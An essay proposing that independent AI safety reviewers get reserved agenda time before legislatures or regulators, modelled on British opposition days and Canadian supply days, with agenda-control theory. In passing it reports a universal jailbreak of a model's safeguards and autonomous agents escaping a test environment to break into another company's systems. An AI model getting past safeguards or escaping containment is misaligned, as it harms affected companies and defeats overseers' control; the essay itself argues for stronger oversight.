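# Reserved agenda time for independent AI safety reviewers, on the model of opposition days

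## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build the most capable AI systems now let some outsiders test models before release, look into accidents and read internal safety documents. These outsiders work for governments, non-profit research groups or firms that the companies hire. In most cases, they cannot make a legislature or a regulator discuss what they find. Reserved agenda time is one possible remedy. On a fixed number of occasions a year, independent reviewers would choose what a public authority has to discuss, much as opposition parties choose the business of the UK House of Commons on opposition days.

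### Findings that no authority has to take up

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to break its safeguards. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. The safeguards mattered because, by AISI's account, the model could carry out a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaw and that its own testers could no longer get past the safeguards. AISI never managed to check the final version properly, and the model went on general release. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim accepted that the repaired safeguards might be perfectly good, but objected that outsiders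 had to take OpenAI's word for it and that the company had no obligation to listen to AISI. Parliament had no obligation to take up the matter either.

Later that year, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed with the company beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. It requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a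 model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

European law also leaves much to discretion. Under the EU's AI Act, the competent authority must respond to a serious incident with a high-risk AI system, for instance by recalling the product. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Commission has no matching duty for the general-purpose models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, and may choose whether to intervene.

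Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems through testing, which developers then fixed before release. Anyone who trusts developers to keep doing this will see little need for a public forum. The argument for one rests on cases where a developer disputes a finding, or says it has fixed the problem and nobody outside can check.

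### Who controls the time

Agenda power is the ability to decide what a body discusses or votes on. In Westminster-style parliaments the government holds most of it, because government business comes first on most sitting days. In the US Congress it lies mainly with the majority party's leaders and the committee chairs. Opposition days are an exception because they are reserved time, meaning sitting time that the rules place under the control of someone other than the majority or the government. The Institute for Government's *Official opposition* explainer lists 20 opposition days a session, 17 for the largest opposition party and three for the smaller ones.

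AI safety gets onto agendas by other routes, but only when a member of the legislature wants it there. In December 2025 Shockat Adam, an independent MP, opened a debate on the subject in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). A reviewer would have needed to find an MP willing to raise the same concerns. American hearings work in much the same way, because the committee chooses the witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The study looks for industry influence on early lawmaking, and begins by tabulating who testified and who did not.

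### The reviewers and how they get in

An external safety reviewer is a person or body outside an AI developer that examines its models or safety practices. Terms in this field are still loosely defined. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model. They define evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. A frontier AI audit, as they define it, does both and relies on deep access to non-public information.

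Hired auditors most resemble the accountants who check a company's books. The developer engages them, usually pays them, and gives them access by contract. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts for non-public access as bespoke, with terms that outsiders rarely see, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The researchers also call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay for audits, so that auditors depend less on the companies they audit.

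Evaluators test what models can do and how they behave, often without a fee. METR, an American non-profit, takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists more than a dozen of them. For most, the developer supplied access and free use of the model. METR could carry out three without any company's involvement because they covered models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download. To test a closed model, an evaluator needs the developer's consent. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. AISI, though part of the state, also relies on developers choosing to let it test unreleased models.

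Embedded assessors have continuing access inside a developer, by agreement with it. The arrangement is very new. In October 2026 a team from METR began work with what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, so the line between an embedded assessor and a hired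 one is not always clear.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows the bargain most clearly. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gets six weeks for the assessment. OpenAI approves its staff, rules on each request for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no money and may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised roughly employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

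If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The procedure Transluce describes has no further step and gives no role to ministers, regulators or legislators.

Official expert panels get their position from law. The AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission's AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model. If the panel needs information from a developer, it has to ask the Commission to demand it. Bills in the United States would have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers. The idea comes from a group called Fathom, and one of its members argues for it in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

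A reviewer's access to a model affects which faults they can find and report. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's answer to one query as its answer to another. For measuring how differently a model treats two groups of people, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access did. A reviewer who sees only a model's outputs may therefore miss some kinds of fault altogether and be unable to raise them in the reserved agenda time.

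### Five rights that are easy to confuse

To "give reviewers a say" could mean granting any of five rights, and it is quite possible to hold one without the others.

- To choose the subject: in October 2020 the Labour Party, then in opposition, used an opposition day to have the Commons debate free school meals over half-term.
- To be heard: Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has testified about AI in the US Senate.
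- To receive a reply: a minister gives the closing speech in every Westminster Hall debate, including Adam's on AI safety.
- To obtain documents: in 2017 Labour used a humble address, a Commons motion that can require the government to hand over papers, to get at material on the impact of Brexit.
- To decide: the European Commission can make a company withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, or fine it.

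AI reviewers mostly get a hearing as guests. In one UK Parliament transcript, a committee welcomes Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and two other witnesses. The chair tells them it is generous of them to come. The committee had picked the subject and would ask the questions. Even a reply may not lead to a decision. According to Parallel Parliament, MPs cannot vote on the topic of a Westminster Hall debate.

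On an opposition day, the party chooses the subject and gets a debate on it without needing a majority. A minister will normally speak, but only a majority of MPs can press the government to answer the party's actual demand, call for papers or carry the motion, and Labour lost the vote on school meals because it did not have one.

### The proposal

Under the proposal, a legislature or regulator would set aside a fixed number of occasions each year for external safety reviewers to choose the subject. A responsible authority, such as a minister or the head of the regulator, would have to attend.

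The basic scheme requires officials to attend but not to respond, though social pressure will make it awkward for them to sit through public criticism and say nothing. A duty to reply, which would oblige an authority to answer a criticism, usually in public and by a deadline, would be an addition to the scheme, as would any right to documents. The power to decide would stay where it is, so reviewers could not vote or delay a model's release.

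The scheme also differs from a trigger right, which is a right to start a procedure, such as a hearing or an inquiry, that others must then carry out. Trigger rights tend to depend on an event, and someone has to judge whether the event is grave enough. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, although few people in the field thought it trivial. Under the scheme, the number of reserved occasions is fixed in advance, so reviewers don't have to show that an event meets a threshold. However, a reviewer who finds a flaw a week before a release might wait months for the next slot.

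If the scheme had existed in April 2026, a reviewer could have put GPT-5.5's unchecked safeguards on the agenda. A minister would have had to attend and would probably have had to explain why the government had not pressed for a final test, though the model might well have been on sale by then. After the Hugging Face break-in, the three investigators could have told a committee which questions fell outside their seven. But they would still have had to withhold the redacted material unless the law that gave them the right to speak also overrode their agreement with OpenAI.

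Reserved time has a serious limit, because it governs what an authority has to discuss but not what a developer lets reviewers see or repeat. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights. A reviewer could be given a whole afternoon to speak and still be barred by contract from presenting the best evidence.

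### Whether anyone has proposed it

Nobody appears to have proposed the idea in these terms. Two web searches and a search of research preprints found no proposal to give AI safety reviewers reserved time before a legislature or a regulator, but searches this limited could easily have missed a blog post or a consultation submission.

The better-known plans mostly concern how to get audits done and done well. Brundage and colleagues recommend eight next steps, including accreditation for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve. None of the eight concerns what a legislature discusses. The researcher Deborah Raji's plan, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, includes a national incident-reporting system, to help decide what to audit first, and a board to certify auditors and set standards.

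The most similar proposal is Anton Leicht's *send them in*, from September 2026. It argues that the US government should secure a permanent place for third-party evaluators inside AI companies, partly because the government lacks the expertise to do the job and partly because stationing officials there would be too intrusive. If a developer seemed close to something dangerous, the evaluators could directly contact someone in government with the power to intervene. Leicht acknowledges that any intervention would still require a separate government decision, and that the evaluators would have little authority beyond what officials asked of them. Officials could therefore hear a warning in private and do nothing about it. On an opposition day, by contrast, the debate is public and the government cannot change the subject, though it can still win the vote.

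## Why control of the agenda matters apart from votes

Political scientists have argued since the early 1960s that part of a majority's power lies in preventing votes from taking place, and counting each side's seats won't reveal that power. A government that expects to win every vote may therefore still have something to fear from a debate it did not choose.

### Power over what never comes to a vote

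In the early 1960s, researchers often studied power in American towns by asking who got their way when the town made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that this method misses every issue that never reaches the point of decision. They used the term "nondecision-making" for confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. The rules on who may put an item on the agenda are among these procedures.

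By their definition, A has power over B only when the two disagree and B gives way for fear of losing something B values more than holding out. Winning is therefore not always a sign of power. A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will see them all pass, but has no power over Congress. Similarly, a safety reviewer who raised only comfortable subjects to keep a developer's goodwill might use every reserved slot without having any power over the developer.

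*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes Bachrach and Baratz's idea of a nondecision for combining covert control by particular people with a general bias in the way a political system works. If a parliament rarely debates AI safety, for example, ministers may be keeping the subject off the agenda, or members may just be preoccupied with other subjects. Reserved time would get AI safety a hearing in either case, but it would take power from ministers only if they had been blocking debate.

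Romer and Rosenthal (1978) made the argument more exact in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*. They modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend as much as possible and who alone can propose a budget to the voters. The voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, a fallback set by law applies. Since nobody else can make a proposal, the voter in the middle cannot hold out for their preferred amount and will accept any budget that is no worse for them than the fallback.

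Surprisingly, a worse fallback gives the official more power. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify the same size of bridge in each case. Romer and Rosenthal suggested a test in Oregon, where a school district could levy a certain amount without asking the voters. That amount grew by 6 per cent a year from a 1916 base. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low base would spend more, because voters who said no would face something close to closed schools.

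Romer and Rosenthal's official gains by making proposals, but Cox and McCubbins explain in *Setting the Agenda*, their book on the US House of Representatives, how a majority party can gain by blocking proposals from others. They were answering the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, who doubted that parties have much effect on how members vote. If Krehbiel is right, each vote should end at the position of the median member, the one with half the chamber on either side, and it should hardly matter which party is in charge.

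Cox and McCubbins reply that existing law lies to the left of the median member on some issues and to the right on others. Suppose a Democratic majority lets through only the bills that move the law to the left. The median member supports each one without being pressured, yet every change in the law that year is leftward. Blocking the other bills can be as routine as a committee chair not scheduling a hearing or the Speaker delaying a bill.

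Cox and McCubbins admit that the example overstates their theory, because some laws are so extreme that even the majority party wants to move them back. The party must also win the key procedural votes, so it still needs some discipline. In principle, a majority of the House could force a blocked bill out of committee through a series of floor votes. They assume that this usually takes too much effort to be worthwhile, which seems to me the assumption most open to challenge.

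 A reserved day matters because it makes that appeal cheap, if only a few times a year.

There is some evidence that blocking powers work as the theory predicts. *An Assessment of State Legislative Research* describes Anzia and Jackman's comparison of the 99 American state legislative chambers, whose rules differ in how much power they give majority leaders to hold up bills in committee or keep them off the calendar. Bills that most of the majority party opposes pass less often where leaders have these powers.

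### A policy line from 0 to 10

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much safety testing the law requires of AI developers. The law now stands at 2. The leadership's ideal is 1, the median member's is 5, and everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal.

A bill at 5 would pass, because more than half the members have ideals above 3.5, the halfway point between 2 and 5, and would vote for it. The leadership would be worse off, since the law would move from 1 unit away from its ideal to 4 units away. The leadership can't get the law down to 1 either, because the median member prefers 2 to 1. Its best course is to schedule nothing. The law then stays at 2, although most members would change it, and no vote records their views.

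If someone outside the leadership gets a reserved day, the rules allow a bill on that day, and members vote freely, then the bill at 5 passes and the law changes. The person who holds the day does not need to bring any votes, because a majority already supported the bill.

If nobody can amend the bill, however, the holder of the day is in the position of Romer and Rosenthal's official. The median member, at 5, is 3 units away from the present law and will accept anything up to 8, which is also 3 units away. A holder whose ideal is 9 could therefore get 8, leaving the law as far from the median member as before, but on the other side. If members can offer amendments, one of them can propose 5 and win. In this respect, a right to choose only the subject is safer than a right to fix the wording as well.

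Next, suppose that the leadership's party has 55 of the chamber's 100 members, and that they vote as the leadership tells them. The bill at 5 then fails by 55 votes to 45, and the law stays at 2 with or without the reserved day.

In this version the leadership doesn't need to block the bill to keep the law unchanged, but blocking it spares members from going on record against a change that their constituents may want. Cox and McCubbins likewise see agenda control as the main technique of a majority party, which would rather not force its moderates to cast risky votes. On a reserved day, the leadership can't keep the bill off the agenda, so its members have to vote publicly to defeat it.

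Whether anything changes then depends on how much a public refusal would hurt the leadership. Moving the law from 2 to 5 would leave the leadership 3 units worse off. It will vote the bill down if bad headlines and restless backbenchers would hurt it less than that, and accept it if they would hurt it more. A leadership that expects the dispute to hurt it by 1 unit might offer a compromise, moving the law as far as 3, provided that this would end the dispute.

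Cox and McCubbins (2012), in *The Costs of Agenda Control*, a chapter of the same book, accept that controlling the agenda has drawbacks of this sort. Their example is a House majority that may come under intense public pressure over a bill pushed by a president from the other party. Few AI researchers can get on the evening news at will, as a president can, so ignoring a reviewer would probably bring much less pressure.

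Howard and Provins (2026), in *When Process Becomes Power*, give another reason to keep expectations modest. They sort the rules of state legislatures by whom the rules help. They class guaranteed debate time for the minority with the equalising rules, which they expect to narrow the gap between the parties without necessarily making the minority more productive. They class the ability to force a vote on a bill with the rules that actively help the minority. Reserved time for reviewers, without a vote at the end, looks much more like guaranteed debate time.

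### Critics who have no votes

Reviewers would be worse off than the 45 members who lost. Those members need only six members of the other side to change their minds, and they can offer support on another bill in return. Reviewers have no votes to cast or trade. If the authority doesn't already want to act, reviewers depend on publicity or on the authority having a duty to reply.

Publicity counts as a sanction in Bachrach and Baratz's sense only if the minister knows what the reviewer wants, dislikes the bad press, dislikes it more than doing what the reviewer asks, and believes it will come. A finding about a chatbot that harms children might meet all four conditions. A flaw in a company's monitoring software seems less likely to, even if specialists think it more dangerous. In any case, a minister may fear losing an AI company's investment more than a week of bad press.

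A duty to reply works even when no journalist attends, and anyone can compare the authority's answer with what happens later. The authority doesn't have to agree with the criticism, so the law in the example could stay at 2 for years. But the leadership would have to explain why, which it never had to do while it controlled the timetable.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The example so far has assumed that members know what they want and that only the timetable stands in their way, but with AI they often won't know whether there is a problem. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators use their own resources to check what officials are doing, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for somebody better informed to complain.

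McCubbins and Schwartz thought that fire alarms usually served Congress better than constant patrols. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) summarises their argument that administrative procedures let private interests tell Congress when officials stray from its wishes, which takes Congress less effort than patrolling. Congress may therefore be in control even when it seems to be doing nothing. Officials who expect an alarm may also behave better in the first place.

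A parliament that hired its own staff to test AI models would be conducting expensive "police patrol" oversight. Reserving time for external reviewers would be "fire alarm" oversight, in which outsiders alert parliament to problems. Such complaints are usually about the regulator, but these would often be about a private company, with the regulator at fault only for failing to act.

An alarm is useful only if legislators can learn something from it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) modelled this problem in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*. In their model, a legislator must choose between the existing policy and an official's proposal without knowing exactly what the proposal would do. An informed outsider, who may be lying, tells her that the proposal is better or worse. A third party may then reveal the truth. If not, she can spend resources to investigate for herself or decide based on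 what she has heard.

Lupia and McCubbins found four things that can help her to learn from the outsider:

- a penalty for lying
- a visible and costly action by someone who knows the facts
- similar preferences on the part of the outsider and the legislator
- a chance that somebody will check the message

If all four are missing, the legislator learns nothing. How strongly a penalty deters lying depends on the chance of a check. If a liar loses 4 units when caught, and the chance of being caught is one in four, he loses 1 unit on average, so the outsider will lie only to gain more than that. The legislator still can't be sure the message is true, but she can rule out the lies that would not have been worth telling.

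Legislators would have some reason to believe AI safety reviewers. Reviewers depend on their reputation, so a false alarm that came to light would hurt them. They would also have reason to save their reserved slots for strong complaints if there were only three a year. Their preferences are more of a problem, because people who go into AI safety tend to worry about AI more than the average legislator does, and a legislator who knows this will discount what they say.

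Checking a reviewer's claims is the hardest part, because the company often holds the evidence. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report, for example, left readers unable to check the report's conclusions. Lupia and McCubbins recommend competition between informants who would enjoy catching each other out. The developer could compete with the reviewer at a reserved session, but nobody else in the room could test the developer's claims either. A second reviewer with the same access would be a better check.

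### When nobody has to answer

Even a perfectly accurate warning gives officials a reason to behave differently only if they expect someone to respond to it. A warning that gets no response may still have some value after an accident, since nobody in office could plausibly plead ignorance, but it will not have prevented the accident.

Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars knew far less about when individual legislators step in than about the procedures that let outsiders complain, even though those procedures sometimes work only if a legislator steps in. The limited evidence suggests that legislators are selective about when they do so. According to MacDonald and McGrath (2016), committees often respond to alarms in ways that make them look good to interest groups and constituents. Napolio and Rezaee (2023) examined the published hearings of all US House committees from 1999 to 2016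 and found that members took part, on average, in only a quarter of their own committees' hearings. They took part even less often when an inspector general, an official watchdog inside a government agency, was involved. This is discouraging for AI reviewers, who would offer much the same kind of independent, technical criticism.

*Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought, and Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that this oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do. But Congress may still respond to many warnings while choosing them to suit itself, and reserved agenda time would take away some of that choice.

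Perhaps legislators are right to be choosy about which alarms they investigate, though. Investigating takes time that they could spend on something else, and a legislator who looked into every alarm would lose the time that relying on alarms was meant to save. The people who raise alarms also have their own interests. Cameron and Gordon cite work by Canice Prendergast on clients who complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when the official wrongly grants one. They also describe a study of American appeal courts, where a dissenting judge can act as an alarm for the Supreme Court. If the judge's views are too extreme, the dissents come too often and the Supreme Court may start to ignore them. Legislators could come to ignore reviewers too, even entirely honest ones, because a large share of alarms may be false when real dangers are rare.

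This is a strong objection to letting reviewers call a hearing whenever they like. It is weaker against a few fixed days a year, because the legislature knows in advance how much time it will lose and the reviewers have a reason to save their slots for serious matters. But a fixed number of days can't make legislators believe what they hear, and they could reasonably discount it.

A duty to reply would help because it moves much of the work of checking from legislators to the minister or regulator, who has more staff and may have legal powers to demand information. Lupia and McCubbins note that officials usually know what legislators want to find out but may be reluctant to tell them. An official who has to answer in public must either engage with the criticism or be visibly vague. Many would choose to be vague, so the duty would need to say what counts as an answer.

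## How opposition days and supply days work

Reserved days for opposition parties grew out of the Crown's need for money, which only the House of Commons could grant. Members made the Crown wait until they had aired their complaints. "Supply" is the old word for the money that Parliament grants to the government. Canada's supply days are still formally connected to supply, but Britain's opposition days have not been since 1982.

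### From grievances to a quota of days

Opposition days come from the tradition that Parliament does not grant supply until the opposition has had an opportunity to show why Parliament should refuse it. The Conservative MP John Nater quotes the standard Canadian manual on this point in *House of Commons Hansard #26 of the 43rd Parliament, 1st session*.

In Britain this tradition became a fixed allotment of days. Under a 1902 rule in the UK Parliament archive of standing orders, supply was the first business on Thursdays, and the Commons had at most twenty days before 5 August to consider the estimates, the government's detailed spending plans. By the early 1980s there were 29 supply days a session. In the July 1982 debate on reform, Labour's Charles Morris admitted that few of them, if any, were used for the estimates (Hansard, 1982). He said that MPs, given a free choice, had preferred to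 debate the controversies of the moment.

The reform split the two purposes. The opposition got 19 days to debate subjects of its choice, and the Commons got separate days for examining spending. A committee had wanted eight of these spending days, but the government offered three, which is still the number. About nine days of regular debates, on subjects such as the armed forces, moved from the opposition's allowance into government time, which accounts for most of the ten days the opposition appeared to lose. John Biffen, the minister in charge of Commons business, said the aim was to keep the balance between the two sides much as it was.

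All 19 days went to the Leader of the Opposition, who could pass some on to other parties or keep them all. The smaller parties wanted a share based on their seats. Morris replied that together they had only 18 seats in a House of 635, and that some of them would be lucky to get any time on that basis. Three years later, in May 1985, the Commons raised the total to 20 days and reserved three for the second largest opposition party, according to UK Parliament records.

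### Britain's Standing Order No. 14

Standing orders are the House's written rules. The current Standing Order No. 14, in UK Parliament's *Arrangement of public business*, gives government business priority except on listed occasions, including the 20 opposition days. The Leader of the Opposition has 17 of these days and may split up to two of them into half-days. The leader of the second largest opposition party has the other three and may split one.

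Only MPs who won their seats under a party's name count towards its rank, so a party can't gain the three days by attracting defectors. The same rule means a party can lose the days by merging with another. The Hansard Society's *Back to Business* (2024) reports that when the Liberals and the Social Democrats merged in 1988, the new party was the second largest in opposition, but the three days went to the Ulster Unionists, who had fewer MPs, because nobody had yet won a seat under the new party's name.

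The 17 to 3 split stays the same whatever the election result. Evans (2024) calculated in *A House more divided* that the official opposition held 74 per cent of opposition seats after the 2019 election but only 53 per cent after the 2024 one. Evans, a former Commons clerk, suggested that a fairer division would give 11 days to the Conservatives, six to the Liberal Democrats, one to the Scottish National Party (SNP) and four half-days to the rest. By convention, the second-largest opposition party should share its three days with smaller parties, but Evans calls the convention "very unclear".

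The order does not specify who picks the dates. In practice the government does, because the Leader of the House announces each week's business, usually on the Thursday before. Party managers talk privately beforehand, and Biffen promised as a minister in 1982 that each side could still veto particular days for the business that supply days used to cover, but this promise never became part of the order. An opposition party can therefore choose to debate a scandal, but it cannot choose the week in which the debate takes place.

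The opposition does have the advantage of surprise. Standing Order No. 14 sets no deadline of its own for tabling the motion, and the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024) tells civil servants to expect only a day or two's notice of the topic, so they have to write a minister's opening and closing speeches quickly.

The length of the debate depends partly on how much time urgent questions and ministerial statements take up beforehand. On a Tuesday or Wednesday, the main business starts between 12.30 and 2 p.m. and normally stops at 7 p.m., so the opposition gets between five and six and a half hours. By convention, ministers avoid making statements on opposition days where possible. In June 2003, the Conservative MP Eric Forth complained to the Speaker that the government had ignored the convention that day and on at least two other recent occasions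 (Hansard, 2003).

The government can also try to rewrite the motion. Suppose that the opposition asks the House to call for outside testing of every advanced AI model, and a minister moves an amendment to delete all of that and praise the government's record instead. Under Standing Order No. 31, set out in UK Parliament's *Questions on amendments*, the House goes through these steps:

1. MPs vote on whether the opposition's original words should stand. If they say yes, the minister's amendment fails.
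2. If they say no, they vote at once on whether to put in the minister's words.
3. If the minister's words replace everything of substance in the motion, the Speaker declares the new version agreed without another vote.

An opposition day can therefore end with the House formally congratulating the government. But government MPs must first vote down the opposition's words, and their votes are public. Under the ordinary procedure, the House votes on the amendment first. A government with a majority can expect to carry its amendment, as PoliticsHome points out, so the House would often never vote on the original text. According to UK Parliament records, the special order of voting dates from October 1979, when it applied to supply days.

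It covers only amendments by ministers. In February 2024 the Speaker allowed a Labour amendment during an SNP opposition day debate on Gaza. According to Evans, the SNP felt that one of its three days had gone to Labour.

Opposition days are less frequent in a long session, because Standing Order No. 14 allows twenty per session and adds none if the session runs long. Sessions usually last about a year, but the government's business managers choose when to end them. Twenty days is about one every two and a half weeks over one year, or one every five weeks over two. The session that opened in June 2017 lasted more than two years. Hansard's *Tuesday 27th March 2018* (2018) records that during this session the Commons agreed to take motions from the Leader of the Opposition the next day "as if the day were an Opposition Day", for up to six hours. The opposition has no right to additional days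 of this kind, which the Institute for Government calls "unallotted".

### Canada's Standing Order 81

Canadian opposition motions are still legally part of the business of supply. Standing Order 81 in the House of Commons of Canada's *Standing Orders of the House of Commons* (2025) provides for 22 allotted days in a calendar year: seven in the supply period ending by 10 December, seven in the period ending by 26 March and eight in the period ending by 23 June. The government designates the days and can bunch them within a period, but it can't save them all for the end of the year.

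The number also changes with how many days the House sits. If it sits for fewer days than scheduled, the Speaker reduces the allotted days in proportion. If it sits for more, the opposition gets one extra day for every five added. A Canadian government therefore can't make opposition days less frequent by lengthening a session, as a British one can.

No more than a fifth of the days may fall on a Wednesday, and no more than a fifth on a Friday. The House sits for only four and a half hours on those days, compared with eight and a half on a Tuesday. Under this rule, the government can still schedule up to eight of the 22 days on Wednesdays and Fridays.

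The order does not divide the days between opposition parties, so they have to agree on how to share them. If two parties give notice of motions for the same day, the Speaker picks one. The House of Commons of Canada's *Financial Procedures*, an official commentary, lists what Speakers usually consider, including how many seats each party has, which parties have already had a turn, and fairness to small parties. The Speaker does not have to give reasons. Reviewers who disagreed about which danger was most urgent would need a similar arbiter.

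The motion can be about anything within Parliament's jurisdiction. Its sponsor must give 48 hours' written notice, and the House votes on it unless the sponsor doesn't want a vote. Nobody can amend it without the sponsor's consent, so Canadian ministers can't replace the opposition's wording with their own and have to accept the motion or defeat it. The last section described how a proposal that nobody can amend may let its author change the law too much, but that danger is slight here because an opposition motion usually expresses an opinion or asks for something and does not itself change the law.

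A government can survive losing such a vote. Standing Order 81 does not make opposition motions confidence votes on whether the government should stay in office, though the opposition may word one that way. On their first opposition day after the 2019 election, the Conservatives won a vote to set up a committee on relations with China, and Justin Trudeau's minority government stayed in power. Defeat on supply itself is much more serious, because by convention a government that cannot get its money has lost the confidence of the House.

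Canada's House of Commons normally votes on supply on the last allotted day of each period. In the debate Nater spoke in, the Liberal Sean Fraser described this as a bargain struck in 1968, which gave the opposition time for motions of its choosing and let the government pass supply in one day. A government that never called the allotted days would put its own funding at risk. It can bring urgent spending to the House on other days, but that debate has no automatic cut-off, so the government must find another way to end it.

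### A day spent asking for more days

Nater and Fraser were arguing about the quota of opposition days. On a Friday in February 2020, the Conservatives used an opposition day to debate Candice Bergen's motion to add three more, one each for the Conservatives, the Bloc Québécois and the New Democratic Party, to the seven due by 26 March. Under the motion, the supply period could run to 2 April if necessary, and no opposition day in it could fall on a Wednesday or a Friday.

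Bergen said the Liberals had scheduled the Conservatives' opposition day on a Friday to punish them for standing up to the prime minister, and called it "a full-out insult". Nater complained that the short sitting left the opposition parties only two full speaking slots. But the rules allow some opposition days to fall on Fridays, and neither accused the government of breaking Standing Order 81.

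The Liberals answered that extra days would come out of government time and delay bills, including one to implement the new North American trade agreement. Bergen replied that the Liberals had refused her offer the day before to speed up that bill. Fraser had a better objection, which was that the opposition wanted to upset a half-century-old balance after less than four hours of debate. He said changes to the rules should go through a committee and rest on consensus.

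Bergen's motion began with the words "notwithstanding Standing Order 81". A simple majority can therefore temporarily suspend the quota without repealing it. The three opposition parties outnumbered the Liberals in 2020 and could try to gain days this way. A majority government could use the same wording to take days away.

### Four other rights for minorities

Other rules give minorities different things, and not all of them let the minority choose the subject.

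| Right | Who can use it | What they get | Source of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbench business, UK | MPs who persuade the Backbench Business Committee | A share of 35 days a session, at least 27 of them in the main chamber | Standing Order No. 14 |
| Monthly day, France | Opposition groups and minority groups | One sitting day a month in each house, with an agenda set on their initiative | Article 48 of the constitution |
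| Committee of inquiry, Germany | A quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house | An inquiry that the Bundestag must set up | Article 44 of the Basic Law, the constitution |
| Minority witnesses, US House | A majority of the minority party's members on a committee | At least one day of witnesses they choose, on the subject of the hearing | Rule XI of the House |

The Backbench Business Committee, which dates from 2010, meets weekly to hear MPs propose subjects for debate and chooses among them. The subjects may come from petitions or national campaigns. MPs from the governing party can apply as easily as those from the opposition. This model might suit AI reviewers better than opposition days because reviewers, like backbenchers, are a scattered group with no leader to control the days on their behalf.

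According to Wikipedia's *Opposition day*, opposition groups in France can use the day to introduce their own bills and force votes on them, whereas a British opposition day is normally for motions. French opposition groups share the day with minority groups, which are smaller groups that have not declared themselves part of the opposition.

The German right is a powerful trigger right, but an opposition with fewer than a quarter of the seats can't use it alone. After the 2013 election, the two opposition parties together held about a fifth of the seats. The majority could have refused to help them, but the Bundestag changed its rules for that term so that 120 members were enough.

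In the US House, the majority still picks the subject, because the minority's right arises only once a committee is holding a hearing. The minority members must ask for their day before the hearing ends, and the rule sets no date for it. A reviewer with a similar right could give evidence whenever a committee took up AI safety, but could not make a committee take it up.

### What a government can take away

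Standing Order No. 14 sets the number of opposition days and their precedence over government business, so reducing either would take a public vote. British backbenchers can't use their own reserved time to amend the order, and Evans notes that the government would have to start the process of dividing the days differently. The days are therefore fairly safe from everyone except the government, which has the most reason to want to abolish them.

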